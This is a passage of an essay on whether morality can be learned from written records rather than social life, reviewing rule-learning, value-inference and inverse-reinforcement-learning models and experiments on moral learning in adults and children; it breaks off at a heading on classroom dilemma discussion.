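Nichols's learner uses a record of verdicts, since someone has to tell her that the examples are violations. The verdicts can be wrong, and May says that what parents or society treat as a violation isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. Partington and colleagues mention a report that the Mbuti, in central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A child or an archivist who reasoned perfectly from Mbuti verdicts would also conclude that stealing from villagers is fine.

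An archivist with files from many societies could learn how many of them disapprove of stealing and how many object to marrying a cousin, which the villager might never find out. This would be an advantage because, on Nichols's account, people decide whether a rule holds everywhere or only locally by noticing how much others disagree about it. Nichols compares this to a child in Australia who thinks July is a winter month everywhere until she sees films in which it is summer. But widespread agreement on a rule doesn't prove that the rule is right, because most societies could be wrong about the same thing.

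May also doubts that being told the rules is enough, because parents who tell children not to lie seldom list the exceptions. He thinks children learn about white lies partly by noticing that white lies go unpunished, and partly because being told one doesn't hurt much. The archivist could count the punishments, but she would have to rely on other people's accounts of how being told a white lie feels.

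In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols also argues that learning a rule brings some motivation to follow it. This may be true of rules a person has accepted as her own, but it isn't true of every rule she knows about. Hart's observer can report that Episcopalians have a rule about taking off hats and feel no motivation to follow it. A learner can also use the size principle equally well to infer the rules of a community she despises.

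### How much people care about each other

The archivist's simplest files contain no verdicts, so she can't use them to learn rules in Nichols's way. She might still learn something about what people value from the sacrifices they make. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, designed a learner that does this. On their model, a person choosing what to do adds up the effects on everyone's welfare, including her own, but gives some people more weight than others. For Ann, the value of an outcome is

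(1 − γ) × Ann's welfare + γ × (α₁ × Ben's welfare + α₂ × Carl's welfare + …)

Here γ is how much Ann cares about others in general, and each α is how much she cares about one person in particular.

Suppose that γ is a half, and that Ann can give up 10 units of welfare so that Ben gains 30. Helping him is worth −5 + 15α₁ to her, so it is better than doing nothing if α₁ is more than a third. If she helps, the learner can infer that α₁ is probably above a third. If she later refuses to give up 10 units so that Ben gains 20, α₁ is probably below a half. These inferences are uncertain because the model assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, but sometimes make mistakes.

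Learning separately how much each person cares about every other person would take too long. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore assume that the weights depend mostly on six kinds of relationship. People may give weight to themselves, to relatives, to members of their own group, to everyone, to those with whom they exchange favours, and to members of a wider circle of cooperative people. If Ann is generous to one cousin, the learner predicts that she will be generous to another, even if it has never observed the two together. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar values, so it can estimate a newcomer's values from what it has learned about the other members.

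The researchers tested this in a simulated society of twenty people in two groups. The learner mostly saw its relatives and others in its own group, as a child would. It soon learned their values fairly well but remained uncertain about the other group's. The researchers present this as learning from sparse evidence. However, the smallest number of choices for which they show results is 500, which is a lot in a society of twenty.

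The archivist could make the same inferences if her files recorded how much each person gained or lost. They usually don't. The simulated learner is given these numbers, but nobody measured Ben's spoiled grain in units of welfare. Even if she worked out how much each villager cared about the others, she would not yet have any values of her own.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two ways a learner acquires values. One is to move towards the values of the people she cares about. Formally, values are represented as weights, and she minimises the squared differences between her weights and theirs, with the people she cares about most counting for most. A child starts out attached to whoever looks after her. If her mother cares about the neighbours, the child comes to care about them and then takes on some of their values. The stronger her attachment to her mother, the less the neighbours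 influence her.

The other way is to change her principles to fit her feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although Huck's principles give no weight to people like Jim. Huck can remove the conflict by giving more weight to black people in general. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare loving a saint, whose values a person can copy, with loving a sinner. The sinner may have no values worth copying, but loving him gives a person reason to adopt principles on which even sinners matter.

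In their simulations, this second process could change a whole society's values. They started with people who cared mainly about relatives and their own group. If a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, impartial values predominated after three generations. If people formed attachments mostly to those they already dealt with, it took about ten. When the researchers switched off the tendency to fit principles to feelings, the society's values hardly changed. Feelings could also make people worse, as when a learner with impartial values came to hate one outsider and ended up caring less about outsiders in general.

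May describes something similar in America, where attitudes to gay people improved quickly among the old as well as the young. He thinks this happened in large part because many people already loved a child or friend who then came out. They could have kept their principles and rejected the person, but many changed their principles. May adds that this looks very different from learning rules by statistics.

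The model doesn't explain where such attachments come from, because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set them by hand. They suggest that attachments could result from love or personal contact, but also from empathy, argument and stories, and they mention *Uncle Tom's Cabin* as a novel that may have had this effect. If the archivist became as fond of Ben through reading about him as his wife is through living with him, the model would treat the two women alike. It doesn't show whether reading could make her that fond of him. If she started out caring only about herself, she could discover everybody's values and still have no reason to adopt any of them.

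In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner and other colleagues published a related model called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It gives weight to other people's payoffs only to the extent that it infers they value payoffs in the same way. It has to take part because it adjusts how it treats its partners as it learns about them. But the model addresses how cooperation could evolve, and it does not test whether a learner who only watched could acquire the same values.

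Heyes's complaint that computational models show only how people could learn morality applies here. A simulated child who weighs up thousands of choices by Bayes's theorem is no more evidence about real children than a chess program is about how people play chess. This is a serious problem for explaining how the villager grew up. It matters less for the archivist, because the question about her is whether anyone could learn morality from records at all. For her, it matters more that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave their learner so much to start with: the six relationships, the ability to recognise relatives and members of its own group, and a wish for its values to agree with its feelings and with the values of people it cared about.

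### The woman who always buys rye

Kleiman-Weiner's learner also started by assuming that people tend to choose what they value. Computer scientists usually make a similar assumption when they use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer what someone wants from what she does. The program observes behaviour and works out the rewards behind it, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program receives rewards and learns which behaviour earns them.

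Suppose a woman buys rye bread from a baker every morning, although white bread costs the same. She may like rye and be good at getting what she likes. She may prefer white bread but consistently fail to choose it. Or she may have no preference and take the loaf nearest the door out of habit. If she does the same thing every morning, watching her for another thousand mornings won't show which explanation is right.

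Moving the loaves around might help, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it doesn't solve the general problem. They model a person as a *reward function*, which is how much she values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. Their first theorem is that even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, her behaviour would be compatible with any reward function, because there is a possible planner that ignores her values and produces the same behaviour anyway.

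Scientists often face several theories that fit the evidence equally well, and they usually prefer the simplest. That would be enough to reject the idea that the pupil who adds 2 is following a rule that changes at 1000. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. An explanation of the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. Three absurd explanations contain hardly anything else:

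- she values nothing, and just behaves as she does;
- she values each thing she does at the moment she does it, and always does what she values most;
- she hates each thing she does at the moment she does it, and always does what she hates most.

A sensible explanation might be that she prefers white bread but thinks rye is healthier, and that she is too sleepy in the morning to remember what her doctor told her. That takes longer to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from the number and variety of human biases that sensible explanations are always more complicated, but they don't prove it. They do prove that, given a reasonable choice of programming language, the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible. They also prove that any sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. A programmer would only have to add two minus signs to turn a description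 of a kind and fairly rational person into a description of a cruel one who consistently fails to be cruel.

The choice between these explanations matters when someone tries to help the woman. A friend shopping for her should buy rye if she likes it, but should do the opposite of nearly everything she does if she is the cruel person who keeps failing. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as choosing reasonably.

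Models that learn values from choices usually assume that people choose what they value, apart from random slips. This assumption rules out someone who always does what she hates, and it works badly when people repeat the same mistake. If a man stays up too late every night and regrets it every morning, the assumption implies that he prefers staying up to being rested. A researcher can explain the regret by also assuming that people give too much weight to immediate pleasures. But someone still has to decide that the mistake is staying up and not the regret.

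People make such decisions about each other all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Some of these may be innate. The archivist might also get some from her own experience, because she knows what it is like to keep reading when she wants to go to bed. She could also read the man's diary, in which he says he wishes he went to bed earlier. But writing a diary is behaviour too, so she would have to assume he usually means what he writes.

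Living with the people he is trying to understand doesn't by itself solve this problem for the villager. He sees their faces when they get what they asked for, and he hears them apologise and complain, but this is all more behaviour, and the theorem already covers an observer who could predict all of it. Village life would help only if it gave him the right assumptions, in the way that McDowell thought teaching could change which similarities a pupil notices. There is some reason to think it does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. This would be surprising if all our assumptions about other people were innate, though it doesn't show that anyone has to learn them in person.

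Some of the archivist's files also contain explanations of why people acted as they did. If a neighbour wrote that Ann went fishing because she was selfish, or because she had forgotten what day it was, he had already decided what she wanted and how well she was choosing. The archivist can adopt his assumptions, along with any mistakes in them. The theorem is therefore a much greater obstacle to learning from choices, with or without outcomes, than to learning from verdicts with reasons.

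### Curiosity and trust

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks a learner could acquire a good deal of ethics without starting from a long list of assumptions. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he asks how artificial systems might become sensitive to ethical concerns and bases his answer on how infants learn. An infant needs to predict what will happen next, and the most important things around her are people. By nine months she can work out people's goals from what they do, and soon afterwards she can relate their means to their ends. To predict what her father will do when he looks for a toy in the wrong place, she has to represent what he believes, even though she knows the toy is elsewhere. Railton thinks the need to predict people pushes her towards seeing situations as others see them, which ethics also requires.

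She needs at least two other things for this to work: curiosity and what Railton calls default trust. Curiosity makes her pay attention to surprises even when they don't affect her. Default trust means relying on her own senses and the people around her before she has any evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she would never get any. She can become more selective once she finds out who is unreliable. A learner like this has at least one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann require, because she will believe the man when he says he regrets staying up.

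Railton doesn't think that children simply adopt the values of the adults around them. He cites research in which three- and four-year-olds from a range of cultures questioned rules they thought harmful or unfair, even when the rules came from someone in authority. This suggests that children get at most some of their values by copying the people they love. But it doesn't show that these children got their idea of unfairness from prediction, since they might have been born with it.

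He also argues that the learner needn't have human feelings. A translation program can learn that "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" should become "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" without feeling nostalgic. Similarly, an artificial system could work out what people want and give weight to it without suffering when they suffer. Companies and governments already make and keep agreements without having feelings.

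The difficult part is giving weight to what people want. A swindler also has to predict people accurately, and he learns from his mistakes as fast as anyone. Railton replies that such people can exploit a community that shares what it knows but couldn't build one. That may be true, but someone who inherits the community's records doesn't have to build one. The archivist could become excellent at predicting what hurts people and still not mind hurting them. Railton's answer seems to be that learners also start out disposed to cooperate. He notes that toddlers in their second year will try to help a stranger finish a task without any reward. If learners do start out this way, some of the motivation was there before the learning began.

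Railton argues that adults judge by imagining people, not by applying principles, and offers as evidence polls he took in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan. His students answered Switch and Footbridge as most people do. He then gave them two more cases. In Beckon, you can save the five workers only by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it. In Wave, you can wave the five workers off the track, but another man will see you, step the same way and die. Between 60 and 70 per cent of students said you shouldn't beckon, and 70 to 90 per cent said you should wave.

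The doctrine of double effect would explain this, since the man's death is a means in Beckon and a side effect in Wave. Railton rejects that explanation because of a case called Loop, in which the sidetrack leads back to the five workers and diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits a large man on the way. His death is again a means, but about 80 per cent of the students would divert the trolley. Railton therefore asked how they would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing the man in Footbridge, and the answers for Beckon were almost the same. In Switch, Loop and Wave, most said their trust wouldn't change. He suggests that when students consider an act, they imagine what kind of person would do it.

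Railton himself calls these polls only suggestive, because they were not controlled experiments. The students may have distrusted the roommate because they already thought he had acted wrongly, in which case their distrust doesn't explain their verdicts. But about a quarter or more of the students thought you should push the man in Footbridge, and only about 5 per cent would have trusted the roommate more for doing it, which counts slightly against this possibility.

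If Railton is right about how people judge, the archivist has plenty of material to learn from. She could read half of a file, predict what Ben will do when he finds out about the roof, and check her prediction against the rest. Railton proposes that machines could learn in a similar way, by watching countless hours of human behaviour and trying to predict what happens next. But he thinks learning goes furthest when it is social. He reports that two-year-old children are no better than chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems on their own, but that the children, unlike the chimpanzees, join in shared tasks and share the rewards. People who trust each other enough to talk can use what others have found out, and over generations they learn far more than anyone could alone.

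The archivist already has much of that benefit, since her library exists only because other people wrote things down and told the truth. But unlike a child in the village, she can't try things out. If she wonders whether Ben would have forgiven Ann if she had apologised on Thursday night, she has to hope that another file records someone apologising in time, whereas a villager can apologise to his brother that evening and see what happens.

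## Experiments with people who learn from outcomes, examples and feedback

If the villager's brother forgives him that evening, the villager may apologise sooner next time. Psychologists describe this as reinforcement learning, in which people, like programs that learn from rewards, tend to repeat what turned out better than they expected. Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman each published a paper in 2013 that used this idea to explain how people make moral choices. Both proposed that people evaluate acts with two systems. A *model-free* system stores a value for each kind of act, based on how such acts have turned out. A *model-based* system works out what the act would lead to in the situation at hand.

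This would explain why people treat Footbridge and Switch differently. Most people have learned since early childhood that pushing someone has bad results, but few have had bad experiences with switches. The model-free system therefore assigns a low value to pushing the man off the bridge, even when the model-based system calculates that it would save a net four lives. The theory also predicts that people will dislike harmless acts that resemble harmful ones. In 2012, Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to perform acts such as firing a disabled gun at an experimenter. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress, although they knew that nobody would get hurt. The archivist has never pushed anybody, so she may lack this reaction unless she can get it from reading.

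### Thirteen dilemmas

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested whether adults change how they make moral choices when they see the outcomes of those choices. They ran four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant read 13 dilemmas, most of them adapted from real events, in which a moral rule favoured one option and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other.

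In one dilemma, you are on a sinking ferry in 1987, climbing a rope ladder to the deck. A man below you has frozen and is blocking everyone behind him. If you push him off, he will probably die, but the others can escape. Pushing him is the better choice by cost–benefit reasoning, but it breaks the rule against killing. In other dilemmas, you must decide whether to resign from a laboratory that experiments on animals, or whether to buy stolen financial records that would convict tax evaders.

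After each choice, participants read what happened next, which depended on their randomly assigned condition. In one condition, following cost–benefit reasoning always led to a good outcome and following the rule always led to a bad one. For example, pushing the man saved all the other passengers, while leaving him there meant they drowned. In the other condition, the pattern was reversed. If participants left the man alone, he soon slipped off by himself and the others climbed to safety, but if they pushed him, his foot caught in the ladder and he took it down with him. Participants rated how good or bad the outcome was and went on to the next dilemma.

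The first experiment had 387 participants. When cost–benefit reasoning led to better outcomes, the share who chose the option it favoured rose from 51.8 per cent in the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent in the last. When following rules led to better outcomes, that share fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent.

People clearly learned from the outcomes, but only a little. After twelve dilemmas in which following the rule would have worked every time, 44 per cent of participants still decided against following it in the thirteenth. That may be reasonable, because the outcome of a dilemma about a ferry is poor evidence about one involving tax evaders. Participants also rated how morally right each act was before they chose, and these ratings changed less than their choices did. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people took the rating question to be about the act itself, regardless of its outcome.

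The participants decided for themselves which outcomes were good. This suited the researchers, who didn't want to take sides between ethical theories. Everyone who read about the drowned passengers already thought it was bad for people to drown, but they could learn which way of choosing tends to prevent it. The experiments therefore show people adjusting a moral outlook, and provide little evidence about how anyone first acquires one.

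Some of what they learned was also purely factual. In the second experiment, participants predicted how acts in new dilemmas would turn out. They were more optimistic about acts that fit the approach they had seen succeed, whether that was cost–benefit reasoning or following rules. Someone can change such predictions without changing any of her values.

Their answers to a questionnaire are harder to explain in this way. The questions were about general principles, such as whether it can be right to harm an innocent person when that is necessary to help several others. Participants who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed agreed with such principles more, by about half a standard deviation. Forecasts shouldn't affect the answer, because the question is only about harm that is necessary and will help. Perhaps the participants had changed their principles, or they may have ignored those conditions,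 as people often do in trolley problems when they are told that there is no other way to stop the trolley.

In the second experiment, participants divided £200 of real money between two charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision. One charity promotes trials in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster, and the other funds more conventional medical research. Participants who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave an average of £97.70 to the first charity, compared with £86.73 from those who had seen rule-following succeed.

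That difference only just reached statistical significance. The third experiment had more than twice as many participants, and the researchers couldn't detect an effect on donations across all of them. They did find one among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned something about how to make decisions in general. In the fourth experiment, they planned in advance to test only for this narrower effect. Participants answered the donation questions about two hours later on average, in what looked like an unrelated study by different researchers, and the effect appeared again. So these participants probably weren't just trying to please the experimenter.

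### Acts and strategies

Suppose a woman pushes the man off the ladder and everyone drowns. She could conclude that pushing people off ladders is a mistake, but that lesson is about an act and won't help her decide whether to leave the animal laboratory. It might help to conclude that sacrificing one person for the sake of others is a mistake, because that lesson is about a strategy for making decisions.

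Maier and colleagues described learning about strategies with two mathematical models. In one of them, each strategy has a value Q, which changes after every decision that used it:

new Q = old Q + α × (how good the outcome seemed − old Q)

Here α is how fast the person learns. If α is 0.2 and the value starts at 0, an outcome that she rates at 50 raises it to 10. A second such outcome raises it by 0.2 × (50 − 10), to 18. The steps get smaller because the outcomes surprise her less. In the other model, she keeps a record of how often each strategy has worked. If she starts as though she had seen a strategy succeed once and fail once, after three more successes she will expect it to work four times out of five.

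The researchers compared models of someone who learns which strategy to use, cost–benefit reasoning or following rules, with models of someone who learns whether to act. They could tell the two kinds of model apart because cost–benefit reasoning favoured acting in eight of the dilemmas and not acting in the other five. In the second experiment, models of learning about strategies best explained the choices of 89 per cent of participants who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed. Among participants who had seen rules succeed, these models did best for only 28 per cent, while models of learning about acts did best for 67 per cent.

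Maier and colleagues think this is because there is only one cost–benefit strategy but many rules. Someone who learns on the ferry that it is best not to kill gets no guidance about stolen financial records. This is plausible, but the models of learning about acts were very crude. They treated every "yes" as the same act, whether it meant pushing a man into the sea or resigning from a laboratory. If this was the best available description of people's learning, it is hard to know what they had learned.

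About 5 per cent of participants fitted the models with no learning. The researchers infer that at most 5 per cent of people would stick to moral rules however badly doing so had turned out, and that everyone else may be "a consequentialist learner". That inference is too strong, because someone could fit a learning model and still have one rule he would never break. For example, a man might refuse to push anyone off a ladder whatever happened, but become more willing to buy stolen records after seeing it go well.

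The researchers also suggest that the closest everyday equivalent to their experiments is learning from stories, in which children find out what happens to characters who break the rules. The archivist could learn from her files of choices and outcomes in the same way, if they were a fair sample. The two groups in these experiments read about the same dilemmas but learned opposite lessons, at most one of which is right about the world. Even so, two thirds of the participants the researchers asked thought they could learn something about real life from the situations and outcomes.

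### A rule about dice

Verdicts can also serve as feedback. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, asked people to imagine that kidnappers were holding two groups of hostages and would let them save one group. Pictures showed each group as the face of a die, with small figures of people inside the dots. Both groups always contained the same number of people, but one was spread over more dots. For example, one group of six might fill two dots with three people each, while the other group filled three dots with two each.

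A computer told some participants they were correct whenever they saved the group with fewer dots, and told others they were correct when they saved the group with more. Both sets learned their rule well within 30 trials. Those who learned to prefer fewer dots followed the rule in 94 per cent of their choices, and continued to do so for another 20 trials without feedback.

People learned to decide who lives by the number of dots, a morally irrelevant feature, as readily as they might have learned a sensible rule. Some may have treated the task as a puzzle, since they had no moral reason to prefer either group. Still, the archivist's files contain only verdicts, so they would mislead her just as easily if the villagers had decided by counting dots.

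In a second experiment, 240 other people learned the same rules, but in the last 20 trials one group was larger than the other. When the rule favoured the smaller group, participants ignored it and saved the larger one in about two thirds of their choices. Kusev and colleagues take this as evidence that people are flexible and drop a newly learned rule when following it would mean more deaths. But participants who had received no feedback saved the larger group 85 to 89 per cent of the time, so 30 rounds of meaningless feedback more than doubled how often people let the larger group die. The people who had learned the rule best were the most likely to stick with it.

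Others abandoned it because they believed it is better to save more people. The two groups were always equal in size while the computer was giving feedback, so the experiment didn't teach them this, and they must have believed it beforehand.

### What other people think

Outside a laboratory, other people usually tell us whether we are right. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, studied what happens when people learn how others judged a case but not why. They took 135 dilemmas from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. One person, for example, hadn't told their partner that they were a millionaire. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas, said how confident they were, saw information about the forum's verdicts and then judged again.

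When participants saw how many forum users agreed and disagreed with them, they changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with 5.3 per cent when they were shown no one else's views. This happened in 27.3 per cent of cases when most of the forum disagreed with them, but in only 7.9 per cent when most of it agreed. The information also made many people more confident. In most cases, however, participants gave exactly the same answer as before.

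Other participants saw how certain each side was. Those who saw only this tended to move towards a side when it was more certain. When participants also saw how many people were on each side, the certainty of those who agreed with them still made them less likely to waver, but the certainty of those who disagreed had no clear effect. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority hold out when it is right, but could also keep people from finding out that they are wrong.

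The researchers don't claim that anyone's second judgement was better than the first. Learning that nine people in ten disagree with you is some evidence that you have missed something, at least if they made up their minds separately. But you don't learn from it what you missed, just as Eleanor didn't learn from her friend what was wrong with eating meat.

People may also forget the numbers as soon as they answer. In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, Jiang, Marcowski and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of influence lasts. Students imagined that a disease was threatening pandas. In one version, they chose repeatedly between losing ten pandas for certain and taking a 50 per cent chance of losing a larger number. Next they guessed what most people had chosen, and the researchers gave them feedback that made the majority look either cautious or bold.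 Then the students made their own choices again.

Students who had learned about a cautious majority gambled 19 per cent of the time, down from 46 per cent. Those who had learned about a bold majority gambled slightly more than before, 55 per cent of the time, up from 48. Both effects were still there three days later, although only 138 of the 471 students recruited came back and passed all the checks. The influence was strongest when students had been most undecided. In a second experiment the researchers replaced the pandas with imaginary money, and a majority again influenced students' choices. People therefore seem to pick up attitudes to risk from one another in much the same way whether or not lives are at stake. It isn't obvious that either majority made the students' choices morally better.

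Calcott and Cushman (2025), in *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, compared two accounts of what changes when people learn about others' moral judgements. Those judgements might temporarily sway a person's choices without changing her values, which they call decision biasing, or they might change the values themselves, which they call value shaping. Value shaping explained participants' choices better, because the influence persisted. This is some evidence that people can acquire moral attitudes from others' verdicts without any discussion. But the influence might also persist because a person has learned what others approve of and still wants their approval.

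### Turning down money

Most of these choices cost the participants nothing, so they are weak evidence of moral motivation. Experiments with the *ultimatum game* provide better evidence. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the receiver rejects it, neither player gets anything. Receivers often reject an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, giving up the 10 cents to punish the proposer, but they rarely reject 90 cents for being too much.

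In *Learning moral values*, FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps (2018) found that people punish unfairness more after they learn that someone else wants to punish it. That study dealt with people who had received too little. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* describes an attempt to teach people to refuse splits that gave them too much. In its first experiment, 200 participants played as receivers and then decided for another receiver, the "Teacher". After each decision, they found out what the Teacher would have preferred. One Teacher objected only to getting too little, while the other usually rejected any unequal split. Then the participants played for themselves again.

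People who had learned from the second Teacher became more likely than the others to reject splits in their own favour, by about 10 percentage points when the offer was 70 cents and 15 points when it was 90 cents. They also rated these offers as less fair. They had learned, at least for a few minutes, to give up small amounts of money for the sake of equality.

The researchers also asked whether participants had learned what the Teacher did with each offer or what she cared about. In a simple reinforcement model, participants learn about each offer separately. In the alternative model, they learn how much envy the Teacher feels when she is behind and how much guilt she feels when she is ahead. In the standard version, an offer of 70 cents is worth 70 minus 40 times her guilt, because she would be 40 cents ahead, so she rejects it if her guilt is above 1.75. An offer of 90 cents would put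 her 80 cents ahead, so she rejects it if her guilt is above 1.125. Somebody who has only seen her reject 70 cents can therefore predict that she will also reject 90. The envy and guilt model fitted participants' choices better, which suggests that people look for the concern behind a series of verdicts and use it to predict new ones.

An assessment published with the paper in the journal *eLife* calls the evidence incomplete. People may have felt less guilty about taking the larger share after watching a Teacher who was happy to take it. If so, that group learned selfishness, and the other group didn't necessarily learn equality. Participants also had no real exchange with either Teacher, because the researchers had fixed the Teachers' preferences in advance and participants couldn't ask why anyone would refuse 90 cents.

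### Children who watch

Researchers were studying how children learn from other people's verdicts long before anyone fitted models to children's choices. Piaget had told children about one child who does a lot of damage by accident and another who does a little damage while misbehaving, and asked which was naughtier. Younger children tended to judge by the damage and older ones by the intention. In 1963, Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald used similar pairs of stories with children aged five to eleven. They first found out whether each child usually judged by damage or by intention. Some of the children then heard an adult judge several stories the opposite way.

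Many of these children began to judge as the adult had, and they kept doing so on new stories after the adult had left. Praise from the experimenter for agreeing with the adult made little difference. Praising children for unusual verdicts without giving them an adult to copy worked much less well, so the children learned more from watching someone else than from being rewarded. That is encouraging for the archivist, but the adult's example could also lead children who had been judging by intentions to judge by the number of broken cups.

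Older preschool children don't copy everything, however. *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* describes an experiment with dolls in which an adult showed children how to punish. The children strongly tended to imitate the adult faithfully, but when the adult punished a doll that hadn't behaved badly, they usually punished the one that had. They had some idea of who deserved punishment, and the adult's example wasn't enough to overturn it. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned this idea during four years of family life or might have started out with some of it.

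Three-year-olds can also infer rules where nobody has set any. In 2016, Marco Schmidt and colleagues showed them an adult who did something with an object once, without suggesting that this was the right way to do it. When a puppet then did something different with the object, many of the children protested. This supports the objection to Heyes that children do more than track how often people do things, because these children had seen the action only once. It also suggests that a child who watches silently can come away with a norm, though in this case the child had invented it. These children had also spent much of their lives hearing adults explain the right way to do things, such as holding a spoon, so it was reasonable for them to suspect that there was a right way to do this too.

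Psychologists have tested babies to find out what children bring to such experiments. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence that a moral sense begins to develop before anyone could have taught it, though preferring a helpful character is very different from thinking that the other one did wrong.

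Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results, so a large collaboration called ManyBabies, which included Hamlin, repeated it in 37 laboratories on five continents. The results, published in late 2024, covered 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the version with a climber, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. In a comparison version, where the characters pushed an object with no apparent goal, 55.9 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The infants watched on a screen, whereas those in 2007 had watched a live show, which may have affected the results. But the new study was about twenty times as large, and it is now hard to rely on the original result.

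Even a clear preference for helpers wouldn't have shown what a learner can do without social experience. By six months a baby has had people feed her, comfort her and smile back at her thousands of times. The adults who read about the sinking ferry had decades of such experience. Researchers can randomly assign who sees which ending, or who learns to count dots, but they can't assign anyone to grow up without other people. These experiments therefore show that people who already have a social upbringing can learn more from outcomes and verdicts alone, but not whether they could have started learning that way.

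## Trials of ethics courses, group discussion and community service

A college can send one class to work in a homeless shelter while another writes essays. Teachers and psychologists have run many comparisons of this kind since the 1960s, mostly to find out how to teach ethics. These trials come closest to comparing learning from records with learning by taking part in social life, although even the students who only read spend time with friends and family outside class.

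### Marbles and role-taking

Many of these trials derive from an idea in Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). Piaget played marbles with Swiss boys and asked them where the rules came from. Younger boys tended to say the rules came from their fathers or from God, and that nobody could change them. From about age ten, boys tended to think the players could change a rule if they all agreed. Piaget concluded that adults teach children obedience, but children get their sense of justice mainly from cooperating with one another. A boy has to follow his father's rule even if he sees no point in it. But he can't force another boy to keep playing a game that seems unfair, so they have to find terms they both accept.

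The ten-year-olds differed from the younger boys in many ways besides having played more marbles, so these interviews couldn't show that other children were responsible. Piaget also seems to have underestimated small children. As Railton noted, even three-year-olds question adults' rules. They may not work out these objections alone, however. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) report in *Moral Development* that by their first birthday children help and hit other people more and more often, and that their families respond with strong encouragement or disapproval.

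Kohlberg asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug from its inventor if that was the only way to save his dying wife. He classified people by their reasons, whichever answer they gave. A boy who says Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison is at the lowest of six stages. People at the middle stages appeal to what others expect or to the law, and people at the highest appeal to principles that they think any fair society should respect. Kohlberg thought that people move up by *role-taking*, which means looking at a situation as each person in it would, and by meeting arguments that they can't answer with their present way of thinking.

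In Kohlberg's theory, friends, families and jobs matter because they give people occasions for role-taking, which means seeing a situation from another person's point of view. The archivist can also do this by asking how Thursday looked to Ben and to Ann, without either of them present. The theory implies that she is at a disadvantage only if she does this less often or less well when reading than she would if she lived with Ben.

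### What the Defining Issues Test measures

Most of the trials used the Defining Issues Test, or DIT, which Kohlberg's former student James Rest developed in the 1970s. Kohlberg had interviewed people about their reasons, but the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* points out that people often can't put into words what guides their judgements. The DIT therefore asks them to recognise good reasons rather than produce them.

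The original version has six stories, including Heinz's. After each one, the person reads twelve considerations and ranks the four most important. The considerations include whether the community's laws will be upheld and which values should govern how people treat each other. The four choices get four, three, two and one points in order of rank, for a total of 60 over the six stories. The *P score* is the percentage of those points that go to considerations from Kohlberg's highest stages, so someone who gives them 24 points scores 40. The test also includes meaningless considerations, such as whether the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying, to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive.

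Two people could disagree about what to do in every story and get the same P score. The score doesn't show whether either of them would have thought of the important considerations without being given a list, or would act on them. It comes closest to measuring moral understanding, but it doesn't measure most of the abilities that Hills thinks understanding requires.

The test also assumes that people who appeal to principles reason better than people who appeal to laws or relationships. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that Kohlberg's scheme undervalued care for particular people. Others thought it favoured the political left. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports that DIT scores typically have a correlation of 0.40 to 0.65 with political attitudes. In 1983, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked conservative students to answer as a radical would, and their scores went up. Evidently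 the students could already recognise the high-scoring considerations but hadn't thought them the most important.

The Center replies that DIT scores predict other things even after researchers control for politics and verbal ability. In one review, 37 of 47 measures of conduct and professional decisions were significantly related to the scores. This is a reasonable defence of the test, but a course that only made its students more liberal could still look like a success. Professional philosophers and political scientists scored so high that Rest used them to mark the upper end of the scale. They may reason better about ethics than other people, or the test may give higher scores to people who talk as they do.

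### Discussing dilemmas in class

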